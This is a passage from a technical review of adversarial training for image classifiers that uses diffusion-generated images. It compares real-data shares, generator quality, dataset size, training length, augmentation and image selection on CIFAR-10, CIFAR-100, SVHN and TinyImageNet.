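| Generator | Largest gain in robust accuracy | Largest gain in clean accuracy |
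|---|---|---|
| VDVAE | 1.07 | none |
| BigGAN | 1.55 | 1.27 |
| StyleGAN2 | 3.73 | 3.45 |
| DDPM | 6.29 | 2.05 |

Each figure is the best result from a sweep evaluated on the test images, and repeated runs on real images varied by about 0.4 points. The robust gains from VDVAE and BigGAN may therefore be partly due to chance, and Gowal and colleagues call only the other two gains significant.

The choice of α matters much more when the generator is poor. Training on generated images alone gives robust accuracy more than twelve points below the best mixture with BigGAN, but only 2.3 points below it with DDPM.

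Gowal and colleagues repeated the sweep with diffusion models on three other datasets and again found a mixture that beat real images alone. The WRN-28-10's robust accuracy rose from 28.75% to 31.23% on CIFAR-100 and by about four points on SVHN. On TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes and images of 64 by 64 pixels, it rose from 21.56% to 26.66%. That gain isn't comparable with the others, because the generator had trained on the much larger ImageNet.

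The next table shows a pattern in the shares of real and generated images that researchers chose. It combines the shares from Gowal and colleagues with those Wang and colleagues used for EDM images, all for a WRN-28-10 and a million generated images.

| Dataset | Source of generated images | Real-data share α | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 0.8 | 55.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | DDPM | 0.3 | 60.73 |
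| CIFAR-10 | EDM | 0.3 | 63.35 |
| SVHN | DDPM | 0.4 | 60.90 |
| SVHN | EDM | 0.2 | 61.85 |
| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on TinyImageNet | 0.4 | 23.40 |
| TinyImageNet | DDPM trained on ImageNet | 0.3 | 26.66 |
| TinyImageNet | EDM trained on ImageNet | 0.2 | 31.30 |

Within each dataset, the share of real images falls or stays the same as the generated images become more useful. This agrees with Xing and colleagues' result that the error includes the generator's bias multiplied by the square of the generated share, so a smaller bias allows a larger generated share. The pattern is only suggestive, because the training runs also differed in length and batch size.

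### The name and the fine-tuning of α

Wang and colleagues call α the "original-to-generated ratio", which is misleading because α is the fraction of all training images that are real. Their value of 0.3 means 15,000 real and 35,000 generated images in an epoch of 50,000. A literal original-to-generated ratio of 0.3 would mean 0.3 real images per generated one, which gives α = 0.23. In the contrastive-guidance paper discussed below, the text describes the parameter η as controlling the weight of synthetic data, but in the formula η multiplies the loss on real images.

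With a million EDM images on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that α = 0.3 gave both the best clean and the best robust accuracy. With five million, they compared 0.3 with 0.2 in three pairs of runs:

| Batch size and epochs | Clean, α = 0.2 (%) | Clean, α = 0.3 (%) | Robust, α = 0.2 (%) | Robust, α = 0.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512, 400 | 91.15 | 91.07 | 64.25 | 64.05 |
| 1,024, 800 | 91.87 | 91.72 | 65.53 | 65.40 |
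| 2,048, 1,600 | 92.16 | 91.88 | 66.34 | 66.29 |

A share of 0.2 did better than 0.3 every time, and Wang and colleagues used it whenever they had more than a million generated images. But its lead in robust accuracy was between 0.05 and 0.20 points, and repeated runs of a similar training setup had a standard deviation of 0.12, so the choice between the two shares hardly matters with a good generator.

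### How often the network sees each image

The share α also determines how often each picture comes up. Suppose training lasts $E$ epochs of $N$ images each, where $N$ is the size of the real training set, and that there are $M$ generated images. The network then sees each real image $\alpha E$ times and each generated one

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,E\,N}{M}$$

times on average. For CIFAR-10, $N$ is 50,000, which gives these figures for some of the runs discussed so far:

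| Generated images | α | Epochs | Views per real image | Views per generated image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million Gaussian | 0.8 | 400 | 320 | 4 |
| 1 million DDPM | 0.3 | 400 | 120 | 14 |
| 20 million EDM | 0.2 | 2,400 | 480 | 4.8 |
| 50 million EDM | 0.2 | 1,600 | 320 | 1.3 |

A real image thus counts for much more than a generated one. For every image to count equally, α would have to be $N/(N+M)$, which is 4.8% for a million generated images and 0.1% for 50 million. With the shares used, a real image has about 9 times the weight of a generated one in the DDPM run and 250 times in the last run. Wang and colleagues lowered α only from 0.3 to 0.2 as the generated set grew fiftyfold.

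Repeating real images this many times causes robust overfitting when a network trains on them alone, but is evidently harmless when most of each batch is generated. In the 400-epoch run of Wang and colleagues without generated images, robust accuracy peaked after the network had seen each picture 86 times. In the run with 20 million EDM images, the network saw each real picture 480 times, and robust accuracy at the end was 67.30%, practically the same as the 67.31% at the best epoch. Perhaps a network can memorise how to resist attacks on 50,000 particular pictures only when little else in the training loss constrains it, though these runs don't test that explanation.

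### Why clean and robust gains can differ

In the CIFAR-10 sweeps, StyleGAN2 images raised clean accuracy the most, and DDPM images raised robust accuracy the most. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process* (Ouyang, Xie and Cheng, 2023) shows in a simple model that the best generated data for clean accuracy need not be the best for robust accuracy.

They use the two Gaussian clouds of Schmidt and colleagues, with centres at μ and −μ. (Here μ is a vector, not the distribution of images.) The generated clouds have the same round shape, but their centres may lie elsewhere, at $\tilde\mu$ and $-\tilde\mu$. With enough generated points, the clean error is lowest when $\tilde\mu$ points in the direction of μ. The robust error against ℓ∞ attacks of size ε is lowest when it points in the direction of

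$$\mu-\varepsilon\mathbf{1}$$

where **1** is the vector of ones. This formula makes sense when every coordinate of μ is at least ε. An attacker can shift every coordinate by ε, which removes most of the signal from a weak coordinate and little from a strong one. Suppose that μ = (1, 0.2) and ε = 0.15. The best classifier for clean data weights the first coordinate 5 times as heavily as the second, and the best robust classifier weights it 17 times as heavily. Generated data that exaggerate the strong feature would then help robustness and slightly hurt clean accuracy. If all coordinates of μ are equal, the two directions coincide and nothing has to give.

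In both cases the error also falls as the generated clouds move further apart. Ouyang and colleagues therefore added a contrastive term to the diffusion process, which pushes the images in a batch apart in a network's feature space. With a million DDPM images for CIFAR-10, this raised robust accuracy from 59.03% to 59.74% and lowered clean accuracy from 86.86% to 86.30%. With DDIM, a faster sampler, both accuracies rose slightly. These differences are much smaller than the gain from using generated images at all. Without them, the same network reached 81.98% clean and 50.42% robust accuracy.

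### Must robustness cost accuracy?

Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by about eight points in 2017. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras and colleagues (2018) argued that no method can avoid such a loss on some kinds of data, using data with one strong feature and many weak ones. For example, the strong feature might be +1 or −1 and match the label 95% of the time, while each of 10,000 weak features is Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other. Each weak feature is almost useless alone, but their sum has a mean of ±300 and a standard deviation of 100, so it gives the right class more than 99.8% of the time.

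An attacker who may change every feature by 0.06 can shift each mean from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features of one class then look exactly like those of the other, and a classifier that relies on them is almost always wrong. The strong feature is still usable, because a change of 0.06 can't turn +1 into −1. A robust classifier has to rely on it, which limits its accuracy to 95%. More data wouldn't help, because the best classifier for clean data and the best one under attack are different functions. Zhang and colleagues' example with alternating strips supports the same conclusion.

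For photographs, there may be no inherent trade-off between accuracy and robustness. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* points out that people classify images accurately and don't notice changes of 8/255, so at least one classifier is both accurate and robust. It adds that large networks can fit even random labels, so they shouldn't lack the capacity for such a classifier. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured real image datasets and found that images of different classes are well separated. When two classes are more than 2ε apart, a classifier that assigns each point to the nearer class makes no errors on the data, and no perturbation of size ε can change its answer. Yang and colleagues conclude that these datasets have no inherent trade-off.

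Their argument shows that a good classifier exists, but not that training on 50,000 images can find it. The drop in clean accuracy that researchers observe might come from the difficulty of finding it.

### A cost that comes from too little data

*Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan et al., 2019) constructs a problem in which the best classifier is both accurate and robust, but adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy when data are limited. The learning problem is convex, so poor optimisation can't be the cause. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, by the same group, analyses the effect in noiseless linear regression, where a three-dimensional example is enough to show it.

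Suppose the true weights are $\theta^*=(1,0,1)$ and the training set has one point, $x=(0,0,1)$, with the correct target 1. Many weight vectors fit this point, and standard training finds the shortest, (0, 0, 1). Now suppose we add a second point, (1, 1, 0), also with its correct target 1, to represent the perturbed examples in adversarial training. The shortest weight vector that fits both points is (½, ½, 1).

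The first weight has moved halfway to its true value, but the second has moved away from its own. Which matters more depends on the inputs. If the first coordinate of a typical input has variance 1 and the second has variance 10, the expected squared error is

$$1\cdot(1-0)^2+10\cdot(0-0)^2=1$$

before the second point is added, and

$$1\cdot(1-\tfrac12)^2+10\cdot(0-\tfrac12)^2=2.75$$

afterwards. A correctly labelled example has nearly tripled the error. The shortest solution splits the credit equally between two coordinates, and this is a bad guess when errors in one of them cost ten times as much.

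In general, the change in error has two parts. With Σ as the covariance of the inputs, $v$ as the part of $\theta^*$ that the extra points reveal and $w$ as the part that remains unknown, the error falls by

$$v^\top\Sigma v+2\,w^\top\Sigma v$$

The first term is the benefit of fitting more points and is never negative, but the second can be negative and outweigh it. In the example, the terms are 2.75 and −4.5, so the error rises by 1.75. The error can't rise if all coordinates vary equally and independently, or if there are enough data to span the whole space. On CIFAR-10, the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training also shrank as the training set grew.

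Robust self-training removes it without more labels. It chooses the weight vector that fits both points and whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to the standard model's. Every candidate in the example has the form (½ + t, ½ − t, 1), and its average squared difference from the standard model's predictions is $(\tfrac12+t)^2+10(\tfrac12-t)^2$. The minimum is at about (0.91, 0.09, 1), where the expected error is 0.09, compared with 1 for the standard model.

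In the noiseless linear case, this never produces a model further from the true weights than the standard model is, with distances measured by Σ. The true weights also fit both points, so they are among the candidates. Choosing the candidate closest to the standard model is a perpendicular projection. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the standard model to the true weights is therefore the sum of the squared distances from the standard model to the chosen candidate and from that candidate to the true weights. The paper also proves that robust self-training reaches the best possible robust error in this setting, equal to its standard error.

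The result implies that the pseudo-labels supply targets for the extra images and also keep the robust classifier close to an accurate one. An experiment with real web images supports this. Robust consistency training used the same unlabelled images as robust self-training, but it had no pseudo-labels and only penalised changes in the predictions under attack. Its clean accuracy was 83.2%, compared with 84.0% for TRADES without extra images and 89.7% for robust self-training.

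It is less certain how far the theorem applies to generated images. It assumes linear models, noiseless targets and unlabelled inputs from the true distribution, whereas a generator trained on the same 50,000 images supplies only an estimate of how inputs vary. In practice, even with half a million real images, the robust network's clean accuracy remained nearly seven points below that of ordinary self-training.

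### Clean accuracy from 2020 to 2023

The table gives clean and robust accuracy, in that order, for a large network (WRN-70-16) trained in three ways. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for ℓ∞ and 128/255 for ℓ2.

| Dataset and budget | Real images only, 2020 (%) | 1 million DDPM images, 2021 (%) | 50 million EDM images, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 85.29 / 57.14 | 86.94 / 63.58 | 93.25 / 70.69 |
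| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 90.90 / 74.50 | 90.83 / 78.31 | 95.54 / 84.86 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 60.86 / 30.03 | 60.46 / 33.49 | 75.22 / 42.67 |

In 2021, generated images improved robustness in all three cases, while clean accuracy rose in one and fell in two. The ℓ2 difference in clean accuracy is negligible. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose by 3.46 points and clean accuracy fell by 0.40 points. A loss that small may be chance, especially as the 2020 network used for comparison comes from an earlier study with its own settings. If the loss is real, wrong labels are the most likely cause. The standard classifier that labelled the CIFAR-100 images was right on only 79.98% of test images, so about a fifth of the pseudo-labels may have been wrong.

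By 2023 clean accuracy had risen across datasets, most of all on CIFAR-100. More images and longer training explain only part of the increase, since Wang and colleagues reached 70.21% clean and 38.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 with only a million EDM images and 400 epochs. Their images were class-conditional, so they didn't need labels from the standard classifier, and were also of higher quality.

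Robust networks are still less accurate on clean images than standard ones, but the gap has shrunk. The standard classifiers that Wang and colleagues trained reached 96.15% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 80.47% on CIFAR-100. The robust networks of 2020 were about 11 and 20 points less accurate, and those of 2023 were 3 and 5 points less accurate. The true gap is somewhat larger, because the standard classifiers were smaller networks and were trained without generated images.

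### The effect of β

On real images, raising the TRADES weight β from 1 to 5 bought the small network of Zhang and colleagues in 2019 six points of robust accuracy for five of clean accuracy. Wang and colleagues varied β for a WRN-28-10 with a million EDM images:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 92.46 | 62.32 |
| 3 | 91.83 | 63.03 |
| 4 | 91.30 | 63.11 |
| 5 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
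| 6 | 90.77 | 63.23 |
| 7 | 90.39 | 63.29 |
| 8 | 90.25 | 63.19 |

Between β = 2 and β = 5, robust accuracy rises by one point and clean accuracy falls by 1.3 points. Above β = 5, clean accuracy keeps falling and robust accuracy no longer improves. Wang and colleagues say that robust accuracy degrades, but the differences among the last four rows are about as large as the variation between runs, so it is safer to say that it levels off.

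Within this range, changing β has only a small effect on robust and clean accuracy, and the low end looks attractive. Choosing β = 3 over β = 5 would lower robust accuracy by 0.3 points and raise clean accuracy by 0.7 points. The comparison with 2019 is loose because Zhang and colleagues used a smaller network and tested it with a weaker attack. Still, we would expect a flatter trade-off if much of the loss in clean accuracy came from a shortage of data.

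### The trade-off in 2026

Many researchers still treat the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy as an unsolved problem of the training method. In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied training images near the decision boundary, defined as those an attack can push across with a tenth of the usual perturbation budget. Cutting the perturbations on these images to a tenth of the usual budget or to zero changed clean accuracy but hardly affected robust accuracy. Cutting the perturbations on all the other images instead removed much of the robustness. Full-strength attacks on boundary images seem to complicate the boundary without making the network more robust.

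The method perturbs boundary images only slightly. It also adds a consistency term that encourages the network's prediction on a blend of two randomly altered, attacked copies of an image to match the same blend of its predictions on the clean copies. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, the method raised clean accuracy from 82.92% to 83.69% and robust accuracy from 46.74% to 47.94%, compared with plain adversarial training. With a WRN-28-10, clean accuracy stayed level and robust accuracy rose by 0.8 points.

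Wang, Ye and colleagues also compare nine earlier methods, from 2020 to 2025, on CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18. Clean accuracy ranges from 52.1% to 60.7% and robust accuracy from 17.5% to 26.4%, but the average of the two stays between 38.0% and 41.6%. The new method's average is 42.1%. Most of these methods raise one kind of accuracy while lowering the other, and progress on both together has been slow.

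Generated images have raised both clean and robust accuracy much further. With a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-100, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reached 59.89% clean and 27.81% robust accuracy. In 2023, the same architecture trained with a million EDM images had already reached 68.06% and 35.65%. The two studies used different training settings, but a gap of about eight points on both measures is too large for that to be the main reason. Papers on new training methods usually leave out additional data to keep comparisons fair, and *Robust Alignment* does so in its main comparisons. Those comparisons therefore don't show whether gentler treatment of boundary images would still help a network that also trains on millions of generated ones.

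## How much do the number and the quality of generated images matter?

In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested whether a better diffusion model would produce a more robust classifier. They kept DeepMind's pipeline nearly unchanged but replaced the DDPM images with EDM images. Their best networks reached 93.25% clean and 70.69% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 75.22% and 42.67% on CIFAR-100. The best earlier networks had robust accuracies of about 66% on CIFAR-10 and 35% on CIFAR-100 without outside data, and about 67% and 37% with extra real photographs.

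Later models have beaten these records. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of small patches, reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10 with the same 50 million images. Huang and colleagues raised this to 72.03% in 2026 by also training the classifier to match the diffusion model's internal features.

### What changed besides the images

The record networks of 2023 had better images than those of 2021, but they also differed from one another in the number of images, the training length and the batch size. These are the CIFAR-10 results with EDM images:

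| Network | Generated images | Batch size | Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 1,024 | 800 | 91.43 | 63.96 |
| WRN-28-10 | 50 million | 2,048 | 1,600 | 92.27 | 67.17 |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,048 | 2,400 | 92.44 | 67.31 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 512 | 400 | 91.98 | 65.54 |
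| WRN-70-16 | 5 million | 512 | 800 | 92.58 | 67.92 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 1,024 | 2,000 | 93.25 | 70.69 |

Wang and colleagues also changed one factor at a time in further experiments to separate the causes. An epoch in these experiments is always 50,000 images, regardless of how many the generator has produced. A run of 400 epochs with a batch size of 512 therefore takes about 39,000 training steps whether there are 50,000 generated images or 50 million. With a larger set, the computing time stays the same and the network trains on each generated image less often.

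### The number of images

The quantity test used a WRN-28-10 trained for 400 epochs with a batch size of 512 and a real-data share of α = 0.3. The last column, calculated from these settings, gives the average number of times each generated image appears in training.

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust accuracy, best epoch (%) | Robust accuracy, last epoch (%) | Clean accuracy, last epoch (%) | Views per generated image |
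|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 91 | 54.37 | 45.29 | 82.59 | – |
| 50,000 | 171 | 55.71 | 48.85 | 85.47 | 280 |
| 100,000 | 274 | 58.85 | 53.42 | 87.47 | 140 |
| 200,000 | 365 | 59.91 | 59.11 | 89.48 | 70 |
| 500,000 | 395 | 62.76 | 62.77 | 90.58 | 28 |
| 1 million | 394 | 63.35 | 63.50 | 90.89 | 14 |
| 5 million | 395 | 64.05 | 64.05 | 90.93 | 2.8 |
| 10 million | 396 | 64.19 | 64.28 | 91.18 | 1.4 |
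| 20 million | 399 | 64.27 | 64.16 | 91.07 | 0.7 |
| 50 million | 395 | 64.53 | 64.51 | 91.15 | 0.3 |

The first 500,000 generated images raise robust accuracy by 8.4 points, and increasing the number to 50 million adds only another 1.8. Generated images also eliminate robust overfitting. Without them, robust accuracy falls nine points between the best epoch and the last. The drop is less than one point with 200,000 images and zero with 500,000, so early stopping no longer makes a difference.

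The last two rows can't show much about the effect of quantity. At α = 0.3, training draws only 0.7 × 400 × 50,000 = 14 million generated images in the whole run, so most of a set of 50 million goes unused. Generated images seldom or never repeat in either run, and the difference of 0.26 points between the two is probably mostly chance. The one-million and five-million sets also differ in more than size, because Wang and colleagues filtered only the smaller one with a standard classifier.

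As the number of generated images grows, training accuracy falls and test accuracy rises. Wang and colleagues infer that some of the EDM images are hard to classify robustly and that the network benefits from them. Their inference seems to conflict with Hu and colleagues' suggestion that generated images help because they are easier than real ones. But training accuracy would fall even if every generated image were fairly easy, because a network that sees an image three times can't memorise it as well as one that sees it 280 times.

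### Longer training

Wang and colleagues explain the small gains beyond 500,000 images by the limited capacity of the WRN-28-10. The length of training matters at least as much. With 20 million EDM images, a batch size of 2,048 and α = 0.2, the same network kept improving well beyond 400 epochs:

| Epochs | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 91.27 | 63.69 |
| 800 | 92.08 | 65.66 |
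| 1,200 | 92.43 | 66.31 |
| 1,600 | 92.51 | 67.14 |
| 2,000 | 92.41 | 67.22 |
| 2,400 | 92.58 | 67.31 |

Increasing training from 400 to 1,600 epochs raised robust accuracy by 3.5 points, about twice the gain from increasing the number of generated images from 500,000 to 50 million at 400 epochs. Another 800 epochs added almost nothing. With real images alone, training for 800 epochs gave no better result than training for 400.

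Longer training runs can also benefit from more images. At 1,600 epochs and otherwise equal settings, the WRN-28-10 reached 66.34% with 5 million images, 67.14% with 20 million and 67.17% with 50 million. Each image was used about 13 times in the first run, 3 times in the second and once in the third. Using an image three times instead of once thus seems to do no harm, while using it 13 times lowers the result by about 0.8 points. If this holds more generally, the number of images worth generating grows roughly in proportion to the length of training.

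Model capacity also matters. The WRN-70-16 was 2.2 points more robust than the WRN-28-10 with a million images and short training, and 3.5 points more robust with 50 million images and long training.

Batch size has a smaller effect. In a test with 5 million images, raising it from 128 to 2,048 increased robust accuracy from 63.90% to 65.50%, and most of that gain came by 512. In earlier experiments without generated images, 128 was the best size for CIFAR-10. Some of the progress in 2023 therefore came from training settings that help only when images are plentiful.

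### Image quality

Giving a diffusion model fewer denoising steps makes its images worse without changing the network, so researchers can test the effect of image quality separately from what the network has learned from its training set. Wang and colleagues varied the number of steps to generate sets of a million class-conditional EDM images, and trained a WRN-28-10 on each set.

| Sampling steps | FID | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
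|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92 | 57.78 |
| 10 | 2.48 | 90.96 | 62.81 |
| 15 | 1.85 | 91.05 | 63.24 |
| 20 | 1.82 | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| 30 | 1.86 | 91.10 | 63.25 |
| 40 | 1.88 | 91.03 | 63.03 |

Going from 5 sampling steps to 10 raises robust accuracy by five points, and the next ten steps add half a point. Beyond 20 steps, FID and robustness both get slightly worse, but the differences are close to the variation between runs. Even the five-step images raise robust accuracy by more than three points over real images alone. That figure may be slightly off, because Wang and colleagues report a lower accuracy for this network under plain PGD than under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger attack.

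They also improved the sampling method while keeping the number of images and the generation time nearly constant. They replaced an older diffusion model's sampler with EDM's in two stages. FID fell from 10.06 to 4.03 and then to 2.98, while robust accuracy rose from 60.53% to 61.29% and then to 61.46%. Clean accuracy rose by about one percentage point in total. Here too, most of the benefit came from the larger improvement in FID.

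Among images from diffusion models, a lower FID goes with a more robust classifier, but this does not hold across different kinds of generator. The five-step EDM images have a much worse FID than the BigGAN images of Gowal and colleagues (35.5 against 13.8), but they gave 1.8 points more robust accuracy. StyleGAN2 images have a better FID than DDPM images but gave less robust accuracy. FID combines several kinds of error into one number, and noisy images that cover the whole range of real ones may be more useful than sharp images that cover only part of it.

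*Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025) reports that a lower FID did not necessarily improve the classifier in ordinary training either. With fewer steps, its method generated images that were too similar to the real ones, which could amplify any noise in the real data.

How much did the change from DDPM to EDM contribute to the records of 2023? Comparing the results of the two groups for runs of roughly similar size gives a rough answer:

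| Network | Generated images | Robust accuracy, DDPM (%) | Robust accuracy, EDM (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 60.73 | 63.35 | 2.6 |
| WRN-70-16 | 1 million | 63.58 | 65.54 | 2.0 |
| WRN-28-10 | 100 million DDPM, 50 million EDM | 63.38 | 67.17 | 3.8 |
| WRN-70-16 | 100 million DDPM, 50 million EDM | 66.10 | 70.69 | 4.6 |

Better images explain only part of this difference. The EDM images were class-conditional, which added 0.9 points in the test with a million images, and label smoothing added another 0.5. If the DDPM runs didn't use label smoothing, image quality and other differences in training account for only about 1.2 of the 2.6 points in the top row.

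The advantage of EDM grows with the amount of data and training, especially for the larger network. The two penalties in the bound of Sehwag and colleagues may explain why. With a million images, both the generalisation penalty and the distribution-shift penalty limit the classifier, but with 50 million or more, the generalisation penalty is small and what remains depends mostly on the generator. Using twice as many DDPM images as EDM images did not make up for the difference. Still, four comparisons between two groups' training runs can't establish this explanation, and nobody seems to have tested it directly.

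### Training on generated images alone

The generator's effect is clearest when the training set contains no real images. Gowal and colleagues set α to zero and varied the number of generated images from 1,000 to a million. More images generally made the WRN-28-10 more robust, whether they came from DDPM or BigGAN. But even with a million BigGAN images, it reached only the 43.34% mentioned earlier, about 15 points below the 58.43% for DDPM.

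The network trained with BigGAN images already classified new BigGAN images almost perfectly, so training on more of them could hardly have improved its classification of photographs. Gowal and colleagues think BigGAN's images may be easy to classify because they lack diversity.

Wang and colleagues found that a million EDM images alone, like DDPM images, gave a better network than the 50,000 real ones. For both generators, mixing real and generated images worked better still, so real images remain useful even with a good diffusion model.

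### Why ordinary augmentation adds little

Data augmentation is the older way to get more out of a fixed set of images. It changes each training image in ways that shouldn't affect its class. The usual kind for CIFAR-10 shifts the image by a few pixels and flips some images left to right. Wang and colleagues compared it with five stronger methods, again using a WRN-28-10 and a million EDM images:

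| Augmentation | What it does | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | shifts and flips | 91.12 | 63.35 |
| Cutout | removes a patch | 91.25 | 63.30 |
| IDBH | scheme designed for adversarial training | 91.08 | 63.24 |
| RandAugment | combines several random changes | 91.14 | 63.12 |
| AutoAugment | uses combinations found by a search | 91.23 | 62.86 |
| CutMix | pastes in a patch of another image | 91.08 | 62.81 |

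With generated images in the training set, none of the data augmentation methods tested improved robust accuracy, and CutMix and AutoAugment lowered it by about half a point. Without generated images, IDBH was the best of these methods, and CutMix had raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by three points in experiments by Rebuffi and colleagues.

The most likely explanation is that augmentation and generated images both keep the network from memorising how to resist attacks on 50,000 particular images. Once a million generated images have stopped robust overfitting, augmentation has little left to prevent, and any unnatural changes it makes to the images can only do harm.

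Augmentation is also less effective than generated images. Gowal and colleagues applied their nearest-neighbour test to augmented images too. For Cutout, CutMix, AutoAugment and RandAugment, the nearest neighbour was a training image in 60% to 67% of cases and a test image in 3% to 9%. For DDPM images, both shares were 29%. A photograph with a patch removed still closely resembles the original, whereas a DDPM image is about as close to test photographs as to training photographs.

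Rebuffi and colleagues had found that CutMix still helped slightly when they trained a WRN-70-16 with DDPM images. Network size may explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues tested only the smaller network, but they suspect that CutMix's effect depends on how it is implemented.

### The cost of the images

Generating 5 million class-conditional EDM images in 20 steps takes 10.9 hours on four A100 GPUs, so 50 million would take about four and a half days. Training the WRN-70-16 for 2,000 epochs takes almost two weeks on eight A100s. By this estimate, generation accounts for about a seventh of the total GPU time. Producing fewer images saves most of that time, but it shortens training only if the network also needs fewer epochs.

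### Guiding the generator

Ouyang and colleagues tried to make each generated image more useful. For the model with two Gaussian clouds, they prove that if the centres of the generated clouds are $c$ times as far apart as those of the real clouds, with the same noise, the number of unlabelled points in the bound of Carmon and colleagues falls by a factor of $c$.

In a simulation with 100 dimensions, exaggerating the difference between the classes helped much more when there were few generated points. Raising $c$ from 1 to 1.5 increased robust accuracy from 65.6% to 76.0% with ten generated points, but only from 82.4% to 83.4% with a hundred.

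In images, the contrastive term of Ouyang and colleagues is meant to produce a similar effect by changing the model's estimate $\hat n(x_t,t)$ of the noise in the current image $x_t$. At each denoising step, the model removes noise according to

$$\hat n(x_t,t)+\lambda\,\nabla_{x_t}\ell(x_t,x_p)$$

where λ sets the strength of the guidance and $\ell$ is a contrastive loss. The simplest version is

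$$\ell(x_a,x_p)=-\log\frac{\exp\big(f(x_a)^\top f(x_p)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k\ne a}\exp\big(f(x_a)^\top f(x_k)/\tau\big)}$$

Here $f$ gives an image's features in a pre-trained classifier, and τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar images. The partner $x_p$ can be the same image one denoising step earlier, and the sum runs over the other images in the batch. Lowering this loss keeps an image close to its earlier state and pushes it away from the others. It also has the unwanted effect of pushing apart images of the same class, so the researchers tested a variant that corrects for this.

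The results on CIFAR-10 are for a WRN-28-10, averaged over three runs:

| Generated images | DDIM (%) | DDIM, guided (%) | DDPM (%) | DDPM, guided (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 56.29 | 56.60 | 56.30 | 56.18 |
| 200,000 | 57.83 | 58.24 | 58.28 | 58.62 |
| 1 million | 59.85 | 59.99 | 59.03 | 59.74 |

Guidance improved robust accuracy in five of the six comparisons, but by at most 0.7 points. At 200,000 images, interpolating between the rows suggests that guidance helped about as much as generating 40% more images with DDIM, or twice as many with DDPM. These estimates are very rough because the standard deviations are 0.1 to 0.3 points. On a dataset of traffic signs, DDPM images raised robust accuracy from 46.03% to 56.01%. Guidance raised it further to 56.27%, but this additional gain is within the variation between runs.

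### Choosing images

One can also generate many images and train on only some of them, but nobody has settled which ones to keep. DeepMind's first report and Wang and colleagues both kept the images that a standard classifier was most confident about, which are mostly typical and correctly labelled. *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction* (Ghosh, Xu and Zhang, 2025) favours images near the boundary between classes, where a small perturbation is most likely to change the prediction.

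Their most effective selection method works as follows:

1. Pass every generated image through a standard classifier and record the features in its second-to-last layer.
2. Group these features into clusters with the k-means algorithm, which places each image in the cluster with the nearest centre.
3. For each image, subtract the distance to the nearest centre from the distance to the second nearest. A small difference means that the image lies between two clusters.
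4. Keep the images with the smallest differences, and add some others so that the network doesn't overfit to boundary cases.

Choosing the images with the lowest confidence worked less well, perhaps because neural networks are often confident even when they are wrong. In a related method, Ghosh and colleagues fine-tune the DDPM to produce images with a small difference in distance, which avoids generating a million images and discarding most of them.

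Nearly the same robust accuracy has been reported with a fifth to a tenth of the additional images. On SVHN, for example, 100,000 DDPM images did about as well as the full million. In Wang and colleagues' quantity test on CIFAR-10, however, using 100,000 images instead of a million lowered robust accuracy by 4.5 points.

Ghosh and colleagues also report that total running time fell to between a quarter and a third of the original. Most of the saving comes from stopping sooner, because robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 peaked after about 100 epochs with the selected images, compared with about 200 with the full set. An early peak is useful when computing time is short, but it probably also means that the network has begun to overfit. Much of the accuracy of the most robust networks of 2023 came from training for 2,000 epochs without such a peak, which may not be possible with a small selected set.

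Boundary images call for caution for two further reasons. A standard classifier is more likely to mislabel them than other images, and Wang, Ye and colleagues found in 2026 that weakening the attacks on them hardly affected robustness. Their finding isn't a direct contradiction, because they defined the boundary by what an attack can achieve rather than by clusters of features, and they weakened the attacks but kept the images.

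The tests that Ouyang and colleagues ran on selection don't settle the matter either. They compared criteria for choosing among guided images:

| Images kept | 50,000 (%) | 200,000 (%) | 1 million (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient of the ordinary loss | 49.47 | 55.17 | 57.11 |
| Largest gradient of the robust loss | 55.23 | 55.42 | 57.18 |
| Most certain prediction | 53.91 | 55.79 | 56.84 |

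A large gradient indicates an image from which the classifier can still learn a lot, while a confident prediction indicates a typical image. The choice of selection criterion made a difference of almost six points with 50,000 images, but only 0.3 points with a million. The best criterion at 200,000 images was different from the best one at the other two sizes. Like guidance, selection seems to matter mainly when the training set is small.

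*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) keeps all the images but runs the full PGD attack only on those expected to matter most, based on their gradients and their position relative to the decision boundary. Since the attack takes most of the computing time in adversarial training, this could save more time than generating fewer images does. The method isn't specific to generated images, but it could be combined with them.

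## How far can more data and computing power take this?

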